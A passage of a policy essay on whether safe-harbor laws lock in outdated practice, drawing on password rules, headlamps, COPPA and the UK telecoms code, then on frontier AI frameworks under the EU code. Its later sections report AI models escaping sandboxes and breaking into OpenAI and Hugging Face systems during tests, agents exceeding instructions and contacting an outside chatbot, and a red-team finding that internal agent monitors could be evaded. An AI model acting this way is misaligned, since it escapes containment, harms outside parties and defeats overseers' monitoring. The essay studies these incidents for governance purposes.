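| Texas (2025) | No punitive damages, for businesses with fewer than 250 employees | One year, or until the standard's own implementation date if that is later |

Connecticut sets the shortest fixed deadline, six months, and offers one of the smallest rewards, a limit on punitive damages. It settled for that limit after trial lawyers objected to an affirmative defence. State senator Joan Hartley told Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* that six months was important because technology changes so quickly. Curtiss doubts that many companies will accept such a tight deadline for so small a reward, and thinks some small hospitals could not meet it however hard they tried.

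All these clauses make companies follow a revision once it is published, but they don't make anyone write one. NIST published version 1.1 of its cybersecurity framework in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024. Ohio's law took effect in November 2018, so for more than five years a company there could rely on version 1.1 and be legally up to date. It then had until February 2025 to move to version 2.0.

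Companies that combine frameworks also have a loophole. If two of the frameworks change, the company has a year from the later publication date to adopt both revisions. If one revision comes out in March 2027 and the other in February 2028, the company could argue that it has until February 2029 to adopt the first, almost two years after its publication.

Besides following a framework, a company's programme in Ohio must be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", so a company that ignored a well-known new kind of attack might lose the defence even if its framework did not cover it. The Utah Code (2021) is more explicit. A company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, did not take known remedies within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of that threat.

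In Utah, a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as notice of a threat. This addresses the worry that companies will avoid looking for weaknesses because a plaintiff could use the records. But it may also let a company find a weakness, do nothing about it and keep its defence.

Critics of Ohio's approach from the start included the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, whose *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* said it would encourage a race to the bottom, because good security depends on current best practice and each company's needs, while the law asks only for certain steps. ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018) contrasts Ohio's shield with the right California created that same year to sue organisations that fail to maintain reasonable security.

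Tennessee and Nebraska have since dropped the framework. According to Crowell & Moring, they protect private organisations from class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless the organisation was grossly negligent or worse. A law like this can't tie anyone to an outdated framework, because it doesn't require following one. It also gives companies no particular reason to do more than avoid gross negligence.

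The evidence on whether these laws changed anyone's security is poor. In 2022 Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, who supports the laws, told Government Technology that it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response. The co-sponsor of Ohio's law knew of no case that had tested it in court, though he thought it might be discouraging lawsuits. Four years later, Curtiss still described the law as untested and said its impact was yet to be seen.

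The nearest statistical evidence is about state laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no measurable reduction in breaches from these laws, and the result held across different time periods and types of company and breach. This isn't direct evidence about safe harbors, but it is a reason not to assume that a security law works because its logic is appealing. Researchers could study safe harbors in a similar way, since states adopted them in different years.

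A federal law from January 2021 resembles the EU code more closely than Ohio's law does. It offers lower fines and shorter audits to healthcare organisations that have followed recognised security practices for at least a year, but it gives them no defence in court.

### Password rules after the advice changed

In 2004 NIST published guidance that encouraged organisations to require a mix of letters, digits and symbols in passwords and to make people change them regularly. It was meant for federal agencies, but companies, universities and auditors adopted the same rules. Bill Burr, who wrote the password advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had written it with very little data on how people choose passwords.

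By then researchers had found that people forced to change a password often alter the old one slightly or reuse one from another account. NIST dropped its advice to change passwords regularly in a 2016 draft and in its final 2017 guidance, which also advised against composition rules (such as "include one digit and one symbol"). Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, stopped recommending regular changes in 2020.

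Many organisations kept their old password rules after NIST changed its guidelines in 2017. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) found that 42.1% of websites satisfied NIST's 2004 guidelines and 30.8% satisfied the 2017 ones, while 16.7% had policies that followed a recommendation from 1985. Some of the gap between the 2004 and 2017 figures may exist because the basic level of the 2004 guidelines is easy to meet. Only 5.5% of sites met the next level up. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) found that 46% of the institutions it examined still imposed composition rules on everyone, seven years after NIST had advised against them.

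The best evidence on the reasons comes from Germany, where the national cybersecurity authority, the BSI, began advising against regular password changes in 2020. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) surveyed companies three times after the advice changed and compared the answers with a 2019 survey. When asked to describe their password policy, 39 of 52 respondents mentioned regular changes in 2019, and 28 of 72 did in 2023. A more direct question in 2023 put the share at 45%. Practice changed fairly fast, but almost half of the companies still used a method the BSI had advised against for three years.

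These companies were probably better informed than most, because the researchers recruited them through the BSI's newsletter. Companies can also use the BSI's compendium to get a security certificate that lasts three years, with an audit every year, so Gerlitz and colleagues expected changes in the advice to reach industry within three years.

In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their companies still forced password changes. Seventeen said it improved security, a view the BSI had already abandoned. Five cited official requirements and three cited customers. Another company was trying to drop the rule, but "the auditor still has to be convinced". Outside pressure was therefore a less common reason than the belief that forced changes worked.

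Some companies also had no replacement for the old rule. The BSI wanted them to detect compromised accounts instead, for instance by noticing logins from two places at once, but 25 of the 66 companies that answered a question about this had no technical way to do so. Adding detection required money and staff time, whereas dropping the old rule was free.

#### The rules that auditors checked

Written audit rules still required regular password changes years after NIST had withdrawn that advice. The payment card industry's security standard, which applies to businesses that handle card data, required a change every 90 days. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, was the first to let companies use a second authentication factor or continuous checks on accounts instead. Companies could still use the previous version until the end of March 2024. NIST itself took until September 2020 to remove maximum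 password lifetimes from its main catalogue of security controls, one of the frameworks that Ohio's law recognises.

A law that refers to the "current version" of a standard can still lag behind the research, because the standard itself can. Nevada shields businesses that comply with the current card standard. In 2019, a Nevada shop that followed NIST's advice and stopped forcing password changes could have lost that protection, because the standard still required them.

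Auditors and legal rewards don't explain all of the delay, because old security methods also persist without them. Researchers showed in 2008 that MD5, a way of scrambling stored passwords, was broken. Gerlitz and colleagues report that about 30% of the breached password datasets from 2021 and 2022 still used it. No safe harbor protected companies for using MD5. Any estimate of how much a legal reward slows changes in practice has to start from how slowly practice changes without one.

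### Headlamps that American drivers couldn't buy

Adaptive headlamps keep the high beam on and dim only the part that would dazzle another driver. In 2013, Toyota asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to allow them. Drivers in Europe could already buy them. NHTSA proposed a rule in 2018. In November 2021, Congress told it to finish the rule within two years, and it did so in February 2022, about nine years after Toyota's request.

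The obstacle was a federal standard that sets the minimum and maximum light a headlamp may send in particular directions. Its tests assumed that a car has one fixed low beam and one fixed high beam. A beam that keeps changing shape fitted neither description, even if it lit the road better and dazzled nobody. The standard had this effect even though it seems to regulate results, since it measures light and leaves the lamp's design fairly open.

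The rules had held back headlamp design before. American cars had to use sealed-beam lamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit of standard size, until NHTSA granted a petition from Ford in 1983. Other countries had long allowed separate bulbs.

Of the five cases, this one has the clearest evidence that a legal text held practice back. The same manufacturers sold the technology where the law allowed it and left it out or switched it off elsewhere. Cost, ignorance and lack of customer interest can't easily explain that difference.

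But the headlamp standard was a legal requirement, not a condition for earning a reward, and a manufacturer that departed from it could not legally sell the car. Manufacturers that complied could still be held liable, because under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The threat of lawsuits could not push companies towards a better headlamp that they were forbidden to sell.

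NHTSA also had a reason for caution. It worried about glare and wanted a track test to show whether the lamps dimmed in time for oncoming traffic. Its final test differed from those used abroad, so manufacturers could not simply switch on their European systems. Some of the delay came from checking a new technology properly, though it is hard to believe that the checking needed nine years.

### Children's privacy programmes

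The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. It also lets private organisations run compliance programmes approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC treats a company that follows an approved programme's guidelines as complying with most of its children's privacy rule, which is a much bigger benefit than companies get from signing the EU code.

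A programme's guidelines must protect children about as well as the FTC's own rule, or better, and the programme must review every member each year. When the FTC changes its rule, the programmes must change their guidelines too. The FTC changed the rule in 2013, to cover the identifiers that advertisers use to follow people between sites, and again in 2025. The requirement to update therefore works, but the FTC left its rule unchanged for the twelve years in between, while children moved from websites to phones.

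The programmes' main problem was weak checking. In 2014 TRUSTe, which ran one of them, settled with the FTC over more than 1,000 annual reviews it had not carried out for companies displaying its privacy seals. It settled with New York's attorney general in 2017 over poor checks for tracking technology on children's sites, but kept its approval to run its programme.

In 2021, Aristotle's programme became the first to lose its approved status, about twenty years after the FTC began approving programmes. FTC staff had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly, and it withdrew before the Commission could vote on revoking its approval.

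Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free Android apps for children in 2018 and concluded that more than half were potentially breaking the law. Apps from certified developers had similar problems. This is fairly good evidence that certification did not guarantee compliance, but it doesn't show that certification reduced compliance, because developers chose whether to join.

This is an example of poor enforcement rather than lock-in. Many companies were not following the code's text, and the organisations that should have noticed depended on membership fees from the companies they checked. Anton Leicht's comparison between private AI auditors and credit rating agencies applies here too.

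The FTC's 2025 changes deal mainly with this problem. Programmes now have to publish lists of their members and report to the FTC every three years on the technology they use to check those members. The reports could also help with outdated methods, since a programme that still reads privacy policies by hand will have to tell the FTC.

### The UK telecommunications security code

The UK code is the closest of the five to the EU code in legal effect. Parliament put broad security duties on telecoms companies in 2021, and the government added more specific requirements in regulations. A code of practice, first issued in December 2022, describes technical measures that would meet them. The code covers companies with relevant turnover of at least £50 million, and those above £1 billion have to carry out some measures sooner.

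The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) states that courts and Ofcom, the regulator, must take the code into account where it is relevant, but that a company may meet its duties in another way. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company isn't following the code, it can require an explanation. The code thus counts as evidence and is the starting point for any argument about whether a company has met its duties. Similarly, the European Commission expects a gap analysis from companies that haven't signed its AI code.

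The drafters tried to mark which parts leave room for alternatives:

- "shall" means that there is probably only one workable technical solution;
- "should" means that the measure is best in most cases, though known alternatives exist;
- "may" means that several options would do.

This is more helpful than a code that names methods without indicating how strictly companies are expected to follow them. It also shows which parts of the text are likely to become most outdated. If engineers find a second good solution to a problem marked "shall", a company that adopts it has to persuade Ofcom that the government was wrong, or at least out of date.

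The government says it intends to review the code periodically, but it has set no fixed interval. Its reviews can draw on regular security reports from Ofcom, which include how far companies have followed the code. The first report covers two years, and each later one covers twelve months. The government also draws on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and on weaknesses that companies find in their own tests.

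The UK government laid the draft revision of its telecoms security code before Parliament on 3 June 2026, three and a half years after the first edition, and either House then had 40 days to reject it. The revision tidies the language and responds to new threats and technology. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026, PDF edition) lists a part headed "New Measures". Unlike signatories of the EU code, telecoms companies do not have to agree to a new version before Ofcom and the courts take it into account.

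There is little evidence about whether the codes froze companies' practice. A new edition shows that the text changed, but companies may have been ahead of it or behind it. Deadlines make practice harder to judge, because companies were still carrying out some of the original measures years after the code first appeared. Ofcom's reports could eventually provide the kind of information that is missing for Ohio.

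### Naming a method, and having to revise it

| Case | Does the text name a method or a result? | Who has to revise it? | What happened to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Mostly a way of organising security, with methods left open | Companies must follow revisions, but the laws put no duty on those who write the frameworks | Unknown |
| Password rules | A method | NIST revised its advice, but nobody had to update the audit rules based on it | The old method declined but lasted for years |
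| Headlamps | A measured result, with tests that assumed two fixed beams | NHTSA, with no deadline until Congress set one | Adaptive lamps arrived about nine years after the petition |
| COPPA programmes | Each programme's own rules, with a minimum set by the FTC | The programmes, whenever the FTC changes its rule | Weak checking and poor compliance |
| UK telecoms code | A mixture, marked "shall", "should" or "may" | The government, with no fixed interval | Unclear, though the text changed after three and a half years |

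The password case supports the common-sense view that a rule naming a specific method becomes outdated. But the headlamp case shows that a rule specifying a result can also exclude a better method because of how it measures that result. Something similar could happen to a code that requires "acceptable" risk if every regulator measured risk with Tarnbrook's hacking questions.

Who has the duty to revise a code seems to matter more than whether such a duty exists. Ohio put the duty on companies, which can only adopt what others have written. In the password case, NIST revised its advice, but organisations that had copied the old version were slow to follow. NHTSA changed the headlamp rule after Congress set a deadline, but this is weak evidence that deadlines work, because it is a single case and NHTSA had already published a proposal by then.

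None of the five cases clearly shows a legal reward causing lock-in. The headlamp standard held practice back through a ban rather than a reward, and habit explains much of the delay with passwords. For the strongest rewards, in Ohio and under COPPA, there is either no data or data about a different failure. The cases make lock-in plausible but don't show how common or large it is.

### What carries over to frontier AI

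The slow spread of new password advice is a poor guide to how quickly new safety advice would spread in frontier AI. A great many organisations set password rules, and Gerlitz and colleagues cite research showing that the people responsible are often unaware of new recommendations or lack the time or knowledge to apply them. The EU code's safety chapter covers only a few providers, which employ many of the people who invent new tests. The AI Office could tell all these providers about the network trial in one meeting.

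The delay caused by copied rules is a closer parallel for frontier AI. If a bank wrote the hacking questions into its contract with Tarnbrook, or an insurer asked for the scores every year, Tarnbrook would have to keep using those questions after the AI Office no longer wanted the results. It could add the network trial, but its testing budget would have to cover both. The risk grows as more documents repeat the code's examples, and a regulator can't remove it by updating only its own text.

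The effect of a safe harbor is also harder to measure with so few firms. Gerlitz and colleagues could compare dozens of companies from one year to the next. If there are ten frontier developers, one company's decision moves the average by ten percentage points, and the company may have made it for reasons unrelated to the law.

AI changes too fast for the American update deadlines. Ohio's one-year grace period is reasonable for a cybersecurity framework that changes every four to six years. But a hacking benchmark that aged as fast as the hardest tier of FrontierMath would be nearly useless by the end of that year. Even in Connecticut's six months, developers could release several models. The UK's three and a half years would be even worse for anything that named a particular test, although it might work for rules about who in a company is responsible for risk.

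Measurement is weaker in AI than in any of the five industries, except perhaps privacy. Instruments can record exactly how much light reaches an oncoming driver, yet NHTSA took years to settle on a test for adaptive headlamps. No instrument measures a model's ability to break into a hospital's network. Tarnbrook would have to defend the network trial with a handful of studies, and a competitor that preferred the old questions could probably find an expert to call those studies inconclusive.

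NIST issued Burr's password advice when there was little evidence, other organisations turned it into requirements, and NIST took 13 years to withdraw it. AI evaluation is at a similarly early stage, so a code that named particular tests today might protect companies for using tests that never worked well, not only outdated ones.

The headlamp case applies least to AI, because neither the EU code nor a cited European standard would forbid a better method, though departing from a standard can be expensive, as it was with EN 18031. COPPA is more relevant to American proposals for private AI auditors. From the start, the FTC could revoke a programme's approval, but two decades passed before any programme lost its place, and that programme withdrew on its own.

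## Has frontier safety practice stood still since the code appeared?

The public record of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose companies all signed the EU code, doesn't suggest that the code has frozen safety practice. If it had, we would expect by December 2026 to see frameworks little changed since July 2025, the same tests run on much stronger models, and new safety measures only where the code names them. Instead, all three developers changed their frameworks or their tests, and the most expensive new measures went beyond what the code spells out. Some changes weakened the developers' promises, which is a real problem but a different one from lock-in.

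Much of the code described what leading developers already did. In the month the code appeared, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched company practices to its safety measures in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered over several years. By its own account, then, OpenAI needed little new work to meet the code, and it could have stopped once it did so if it had wanted only the legal reward.

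### What three developers changed

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | Google DeepMind redefines its first danger threshold for hacking and adds a harder set of hacking challenges | Unclear for the threshold, stricter for the test | The old challenges would soon be inadequate |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause and the fixed protections tied to each capability level | Looser | Lessons from more than two years of using the policy |
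| February 2026 | Anthropic adds a safety roadmap and risk reports | Stricter | More transparency and accountability |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a second framework | Mostly documentation | The EU code and California's SB 53 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires new monitoring during training and starts rewriting its main framework | Stricter | A break-in by one of its models, and the hacking ability of another |
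| September to November 2026 | OpenAI moves frontier training offline and introduces new safety reviews | Stricter | Further incidents, and more capable models |
| October 2026 | Anthropic completes an automated system for attacking its own safeguards | Stricter | More sophisticated attackers in future |

The code appears as a reason only once, for a document.

### Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause

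Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set levels of dangerous capability, specified the protections each level required, and committed the company to a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

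The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and barriers to release, and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, replied that the old commitments were never as hard as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is accurate, but the old wording would at least have required Anthropic to publicly withdraw a clear promise before breaking it.

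The change could also affect what the EU code requires. METR lists a commitment to halt development among the common elements of developers' frameworks. Since best practice under the code depends on what providers accept, such a commitment could stop counting as best practice if other companies follow Anthropic. The code would still forbid Anthropic from releasing a model with unacceptable risk, but it provides a much weaker basis for asking the company to stop training one.

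If a legal text had frozen Anthropic's practice, the company wouldn't have rewritten its policy like this and then kept revising it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The new policy had four numbered revisions in 134 days, or about one every five weeks, while the EU code is reviewed every two years. The main headings stayed the same, so these were changes of detail, and frequent revision doesn't by itself indicate better safety.

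Anthropic's testing of its safeguards gives clearer evidence of improvement. The company had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its protections. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method to test the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the hundreds of people in the outside programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the results of outside testing between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it invested in a new method when the old one would probably have satisfied the code.

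### Google changed the test and the threshold together

Google DeepMind's changes to its safety framework show how hard it can be to tell an improvement from a loosening. Watchorn and Frederiksen, of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared the February 2025 version with the September 2025 version, which came out two months before Gemini 3 Pro.

Google had been testing its models on 12 hard hacking challenges. Its Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Google wrote that it had expected these challenges to become inadequate and had developed harder, more realistic ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 new challenges.

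Google's old set of hacking questions was close to saturation, and the company had a replacement ready before the next model could make the old set useless. This is almost exactly what Tarnbrook fails to do with its old hacking questions. The lock-in prediction was wrong on this point.

But Google had also changed the threshold. In the February version, a model crossed it by helping enough with major cyberattacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. In the September version, a model crosses it if its help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Watchorn and Frederiksen argue that a model could therefore drop below the threshold without becoming any safer.

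They don't show that this happened to Gemini 3 Pro. Solving 11 of 12 challenges is a sign of skill, but it doesn't measure how much cheaper a real attack would be. The new definition is also closer to what people care about, since a minor attack may do little damage even if it becomes ten times cheaper. But severe harm is harder to measure than cost, so outsiders are less likely to prove that a model has crossed the threshold. Because Google reported results on both sets of challenges, critics could at least compare them.

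### OpenAI keeps one framework for the law and another for itself

OpenAI published its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023 and updated it in April 2025, before the EU code was finished. On 28 May 2026 it added a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced that it explains how the company's practices align with the code and with California's SB 53. This document is the public summary of the framework that the code requires, and OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI says it will keep developing the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law.

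The code shaped the second document, which covers the code's four named risks and describes some of them in nearly the same words. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, with the same kinds of exceptions the code allows. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes within 30 days.

In some places, OpenAI promises less in its public summary than the code seems to require. The code calls for capability tiers for each of the four risks, but OpenAI has none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release addresses this risk better than testing beforehand. It also says it "may" ask outside experts for input, although the code normally requires outside evaluation. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be more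 definite. If it isn't, OpenAI is falling short of the code, which is the opposite of lock-in.

One fixed date in the document makes sense. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with known biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each new model with the AI tools available at the time, every model might seem to add only a little, however dangerous the total had become. OpenAI can keep this baseline and still update the tests it uses to measure harm.

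Separating the two frameworks makes lock-in less likely in one way, because OpenAI can improve its own practice without changing the text that regulators read. But those improvements have weaker legal backing. SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes, so a cautious legal department will put as little as possible into it. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates to the governance framework and decide which updates it needs to stay state of the art. If the company later dropped a practice that appears only in the other framework, a regulator would find it harder to object.

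Smaller developers may start from a common template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code into language that a company can copy and marks where each passage comes from. METR revised it between August and November 2025, adding material from SB 53 and a section on risks from internal use. In November, METR also warned that it did not believe the example was state of the art. A developer that copied it unchanged would therefore have trouble meeting the code's first commitment, to adopt a state-of-the-art framework.

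OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which describes how its work supports the code, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It lists testing before release, system cards, outside red-teamers and the two frameworks, and presents most of this as work that had gone on for years. Its most specific example of adapting to new risks is a programme that gives vetted cyber defenders access to OpenAI's strongest hacking models. The account is weak evidence of compliance because it doesn't go through the code's measures one by one, but it supports the view that OpenAI saw the code largely as a description of what it was already doing.

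### Models that entered outside systems

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards turned down to show what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

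Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's governance framework had listed among its security measures limits on outgoing connections and sandboxing, which confines a running model to a closed environment. Sandboxing didn't work in this case.

Other developers had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In August 2026, CNN reported that Meta had also confirmed an incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and Google confirmed one in September.

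More cases at OpenAI followed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while gathering information from US government websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. On 20 September an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work.

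### Safety measures that the code did not spell out

OpenAI's first large response came on 18 August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed it to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework already required safeguards during development for any model at that level, whether or not the company planned to release it. So a voluntary rule from April 2025, older than the code, helped force the company to act.

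OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes new monitoring that reads a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model.

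On 28 September OpenAI went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

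OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules the company had adopted by then. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them:

- Frontier models train without a connection to the internet, and OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break the containment.
- Once staff order a halt, a central system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds.
- A model has to pass a safety review before employees use it in their normal work, and another before the public can use it.
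- If any safeguard fails, the company investigates even when nobody was harmed, and any employee can propose that it publish the case.

Signatories to the code commit to assessing the risk of losing control over a model and keeping that risk acceptable, so OpenAI's rules serve the code's purpose. But the code doesn't require offline training or a time limit for stopping a model, so OpenAI went beyond the measures it names.

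Monitoring that takes a fifth more computing power and a pause in training are both expensive and done mostly for outsiders, which is the kind of work a safe harbor is most likely to discourage. But OpenAI also had its own interests to protect, since the models had broken into its research systems and the incident had made news around the world.

Before July, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, and this is the best candidate for a case of lock-in in the record. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI held back because it had satisfied the code. A focus on legal compliance may have led the company to pay too little attention to research models, since the code mainly covers models on the market, but Pachocki's explanation is simpler.

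### Does the Act cover models that stay inside the company?

The AI Act should be clearer about whether it covers tests like OpenAI's. The Act puts duties on companies that place models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. On a narrow reading, the Act doesn't cover a model that a company keeps internal, however dangerous it is.

The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, support a broader reading. Under them, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and the provider must assess risk from then on. Everything the provider later develops from the same run counts as part of the same model. OpenAI's duties could therefore have covered its research model if that model shared a pre-training run with a product sold in Europe, but might not have if it came from a separate run.

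OpenAI's governance framework is fairly narrow. It applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal models, when the risk is that a model will get around oversight. The provision for internal models could cover the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI decides when to apply it.

The uncertainty matters for lock-in because a phrase like "state of the art" can only update duties that already exist. If the Act doesn't cover a model in testing, the law would not come to require better methods for containing it as they develop. The code would have a gap there from the start, and OpenAI's new rules would remain voluntary.

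In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, following earlier requests to both companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

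These questions are about what the companies learned. A supervisor checking only adherence to the text would have asked whether the required incident reports arrived on time. If the AI Office keeps asking questions like these, a signatory can't assume that its July 2025 methods will still be good enough. But the Commission has not yet shown what it will do about an unsatisfactory answer.

### What outside assessments add

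Companies choose what to announce, so their announcements are a poor measure of practice. The most systematic outside comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve developers' published frameworks in December 2025. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

Five months after the code appeared, most frameworks were far below what some competitor had already promised. It is hard to explain this as practice freezing at the level the code requires, because the code requires a state-of-the-art framework and these were not close. The scores predate the third version of Anthropic's framework and all of OpenAI's changes in 2026. Scoring the frameworks again with the same criteria would show whether the median has moved, though only for what companies commit to in writing.

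METR assessed actual practice in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they began. Outsiders learn much more from this kind of access than from a framework, but the assessment covers only one safeguard at one company, and OpenAI had to agree to it.

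Outsiders have also pointed to steps backward. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite finding its reasoning harder to monitor than before. The company treated the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Anthropic did not give the UK government's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

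Neither decision involved a company keeping to an old method. In the Astra case, OpenAI measured the problem, reported it and went ahead. A company can follow current testing practice and still accept more risk than it did a year earlier, because the code leaves the company to propose how much risk is acceptable.

An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, summarised by Uuk, asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including their evaluation results. Its signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The same weakness limits any test of lock-in, because an outdated evaluation in a Model Report that only the AI Office can read would not appear in the public record.

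### Signatories compared with Meta

Meta is almost the only large American AI developer that hasn't signed the code, so comparing it with signatories can at most suggest what difference the code made. Models from Meta and three signatories all entered outside systems in the same summer, which shows that signing did not prevent such failures. It doesn't show that signing was useless, because the number of known incidents depends on how many risky tests a company runs and how willing it is to report what went wrong.

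California's SB 53 makes the comparison harder still, because it applies to Meta too. OpenAI's governance framework serves both SB 53 and the EU code, so nobody can tell which of the two led to a given sentence. If Meta and Google both improved their frameworks in 2026, the improvement might be due more to SB 53 than to the code.

xAI could be a useful second comparison. Since it signed only the safety chapter, it presumably valued the legal reward for safety more than it disliked the requirements. If the reward discourages extra effort, a company that signed for that reason is a better place to look for it than Anthropic, which had published a framework two years before the code existed.

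### Why practice changed

The dates suggest that companies wrote documents because of the law and changed their operations because something had gone wrong. OpenAI published its governance framework two months before enforcement began, and its account of the code two days before. It changed how it trains and contains models after the July break-in and the September incident.

The incident and Astra's own abilities explain the timing of OpenAI's new monitoring better than enforcement does, though enforcement could have contributed. The Commission gained its powers on 2 August 2026, 16 days before OpenAI announced the monitoring, and a company that expects questions about an incident has good reason to fix the cause first. But OpenAI had begun to monitor all of Astra's work with tools by 7 August, and it is unlikely to have built a system with a 20% computing overhead in response to five days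 of concern about a regulator.

Public and political pressure to slow down grew at the same time. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts were urging companies to do so, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. But competition pushed companies the other way. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels has warned that fierce rivalry is bringing powerful models to market without enough safety testing. Competition can explain why a company would release a model that is harder to monitor, or withdraw a promise to pause, even if safe harbors had no effect.

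At these three developers, practice did not stay at its 2025 level in hacking tests, attacks on safeguards or the containment of models in training. The record can't establish what caused each change, but the causes don't matter here because lock-in requires practice to have stood still.

This is weaker evidence about safe harbors in general, because signing the EU code brings only a small legal benefit, and for most of the period nobody could enforce the duties behind it. A company with full immunity for following the code might have reacted more slowly to the Hugging Face break-in. The record is also skewed toward companies that attract a lot of attention, and a small signatory still running its 2025 tests would probably go unreported.

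OpenAI's next yearly assessment of its governance framework will be a more direct test. The company could write its rules on offline training and fast halts into the framework, where regulators can hold it to them. If it left them out but kept following them, only the legal text would lag behind its practice. Under lock-in, OpenAI would instead let the expensive measures lapse once the memory of July 2026 had faded, and point to a framework that never required them.

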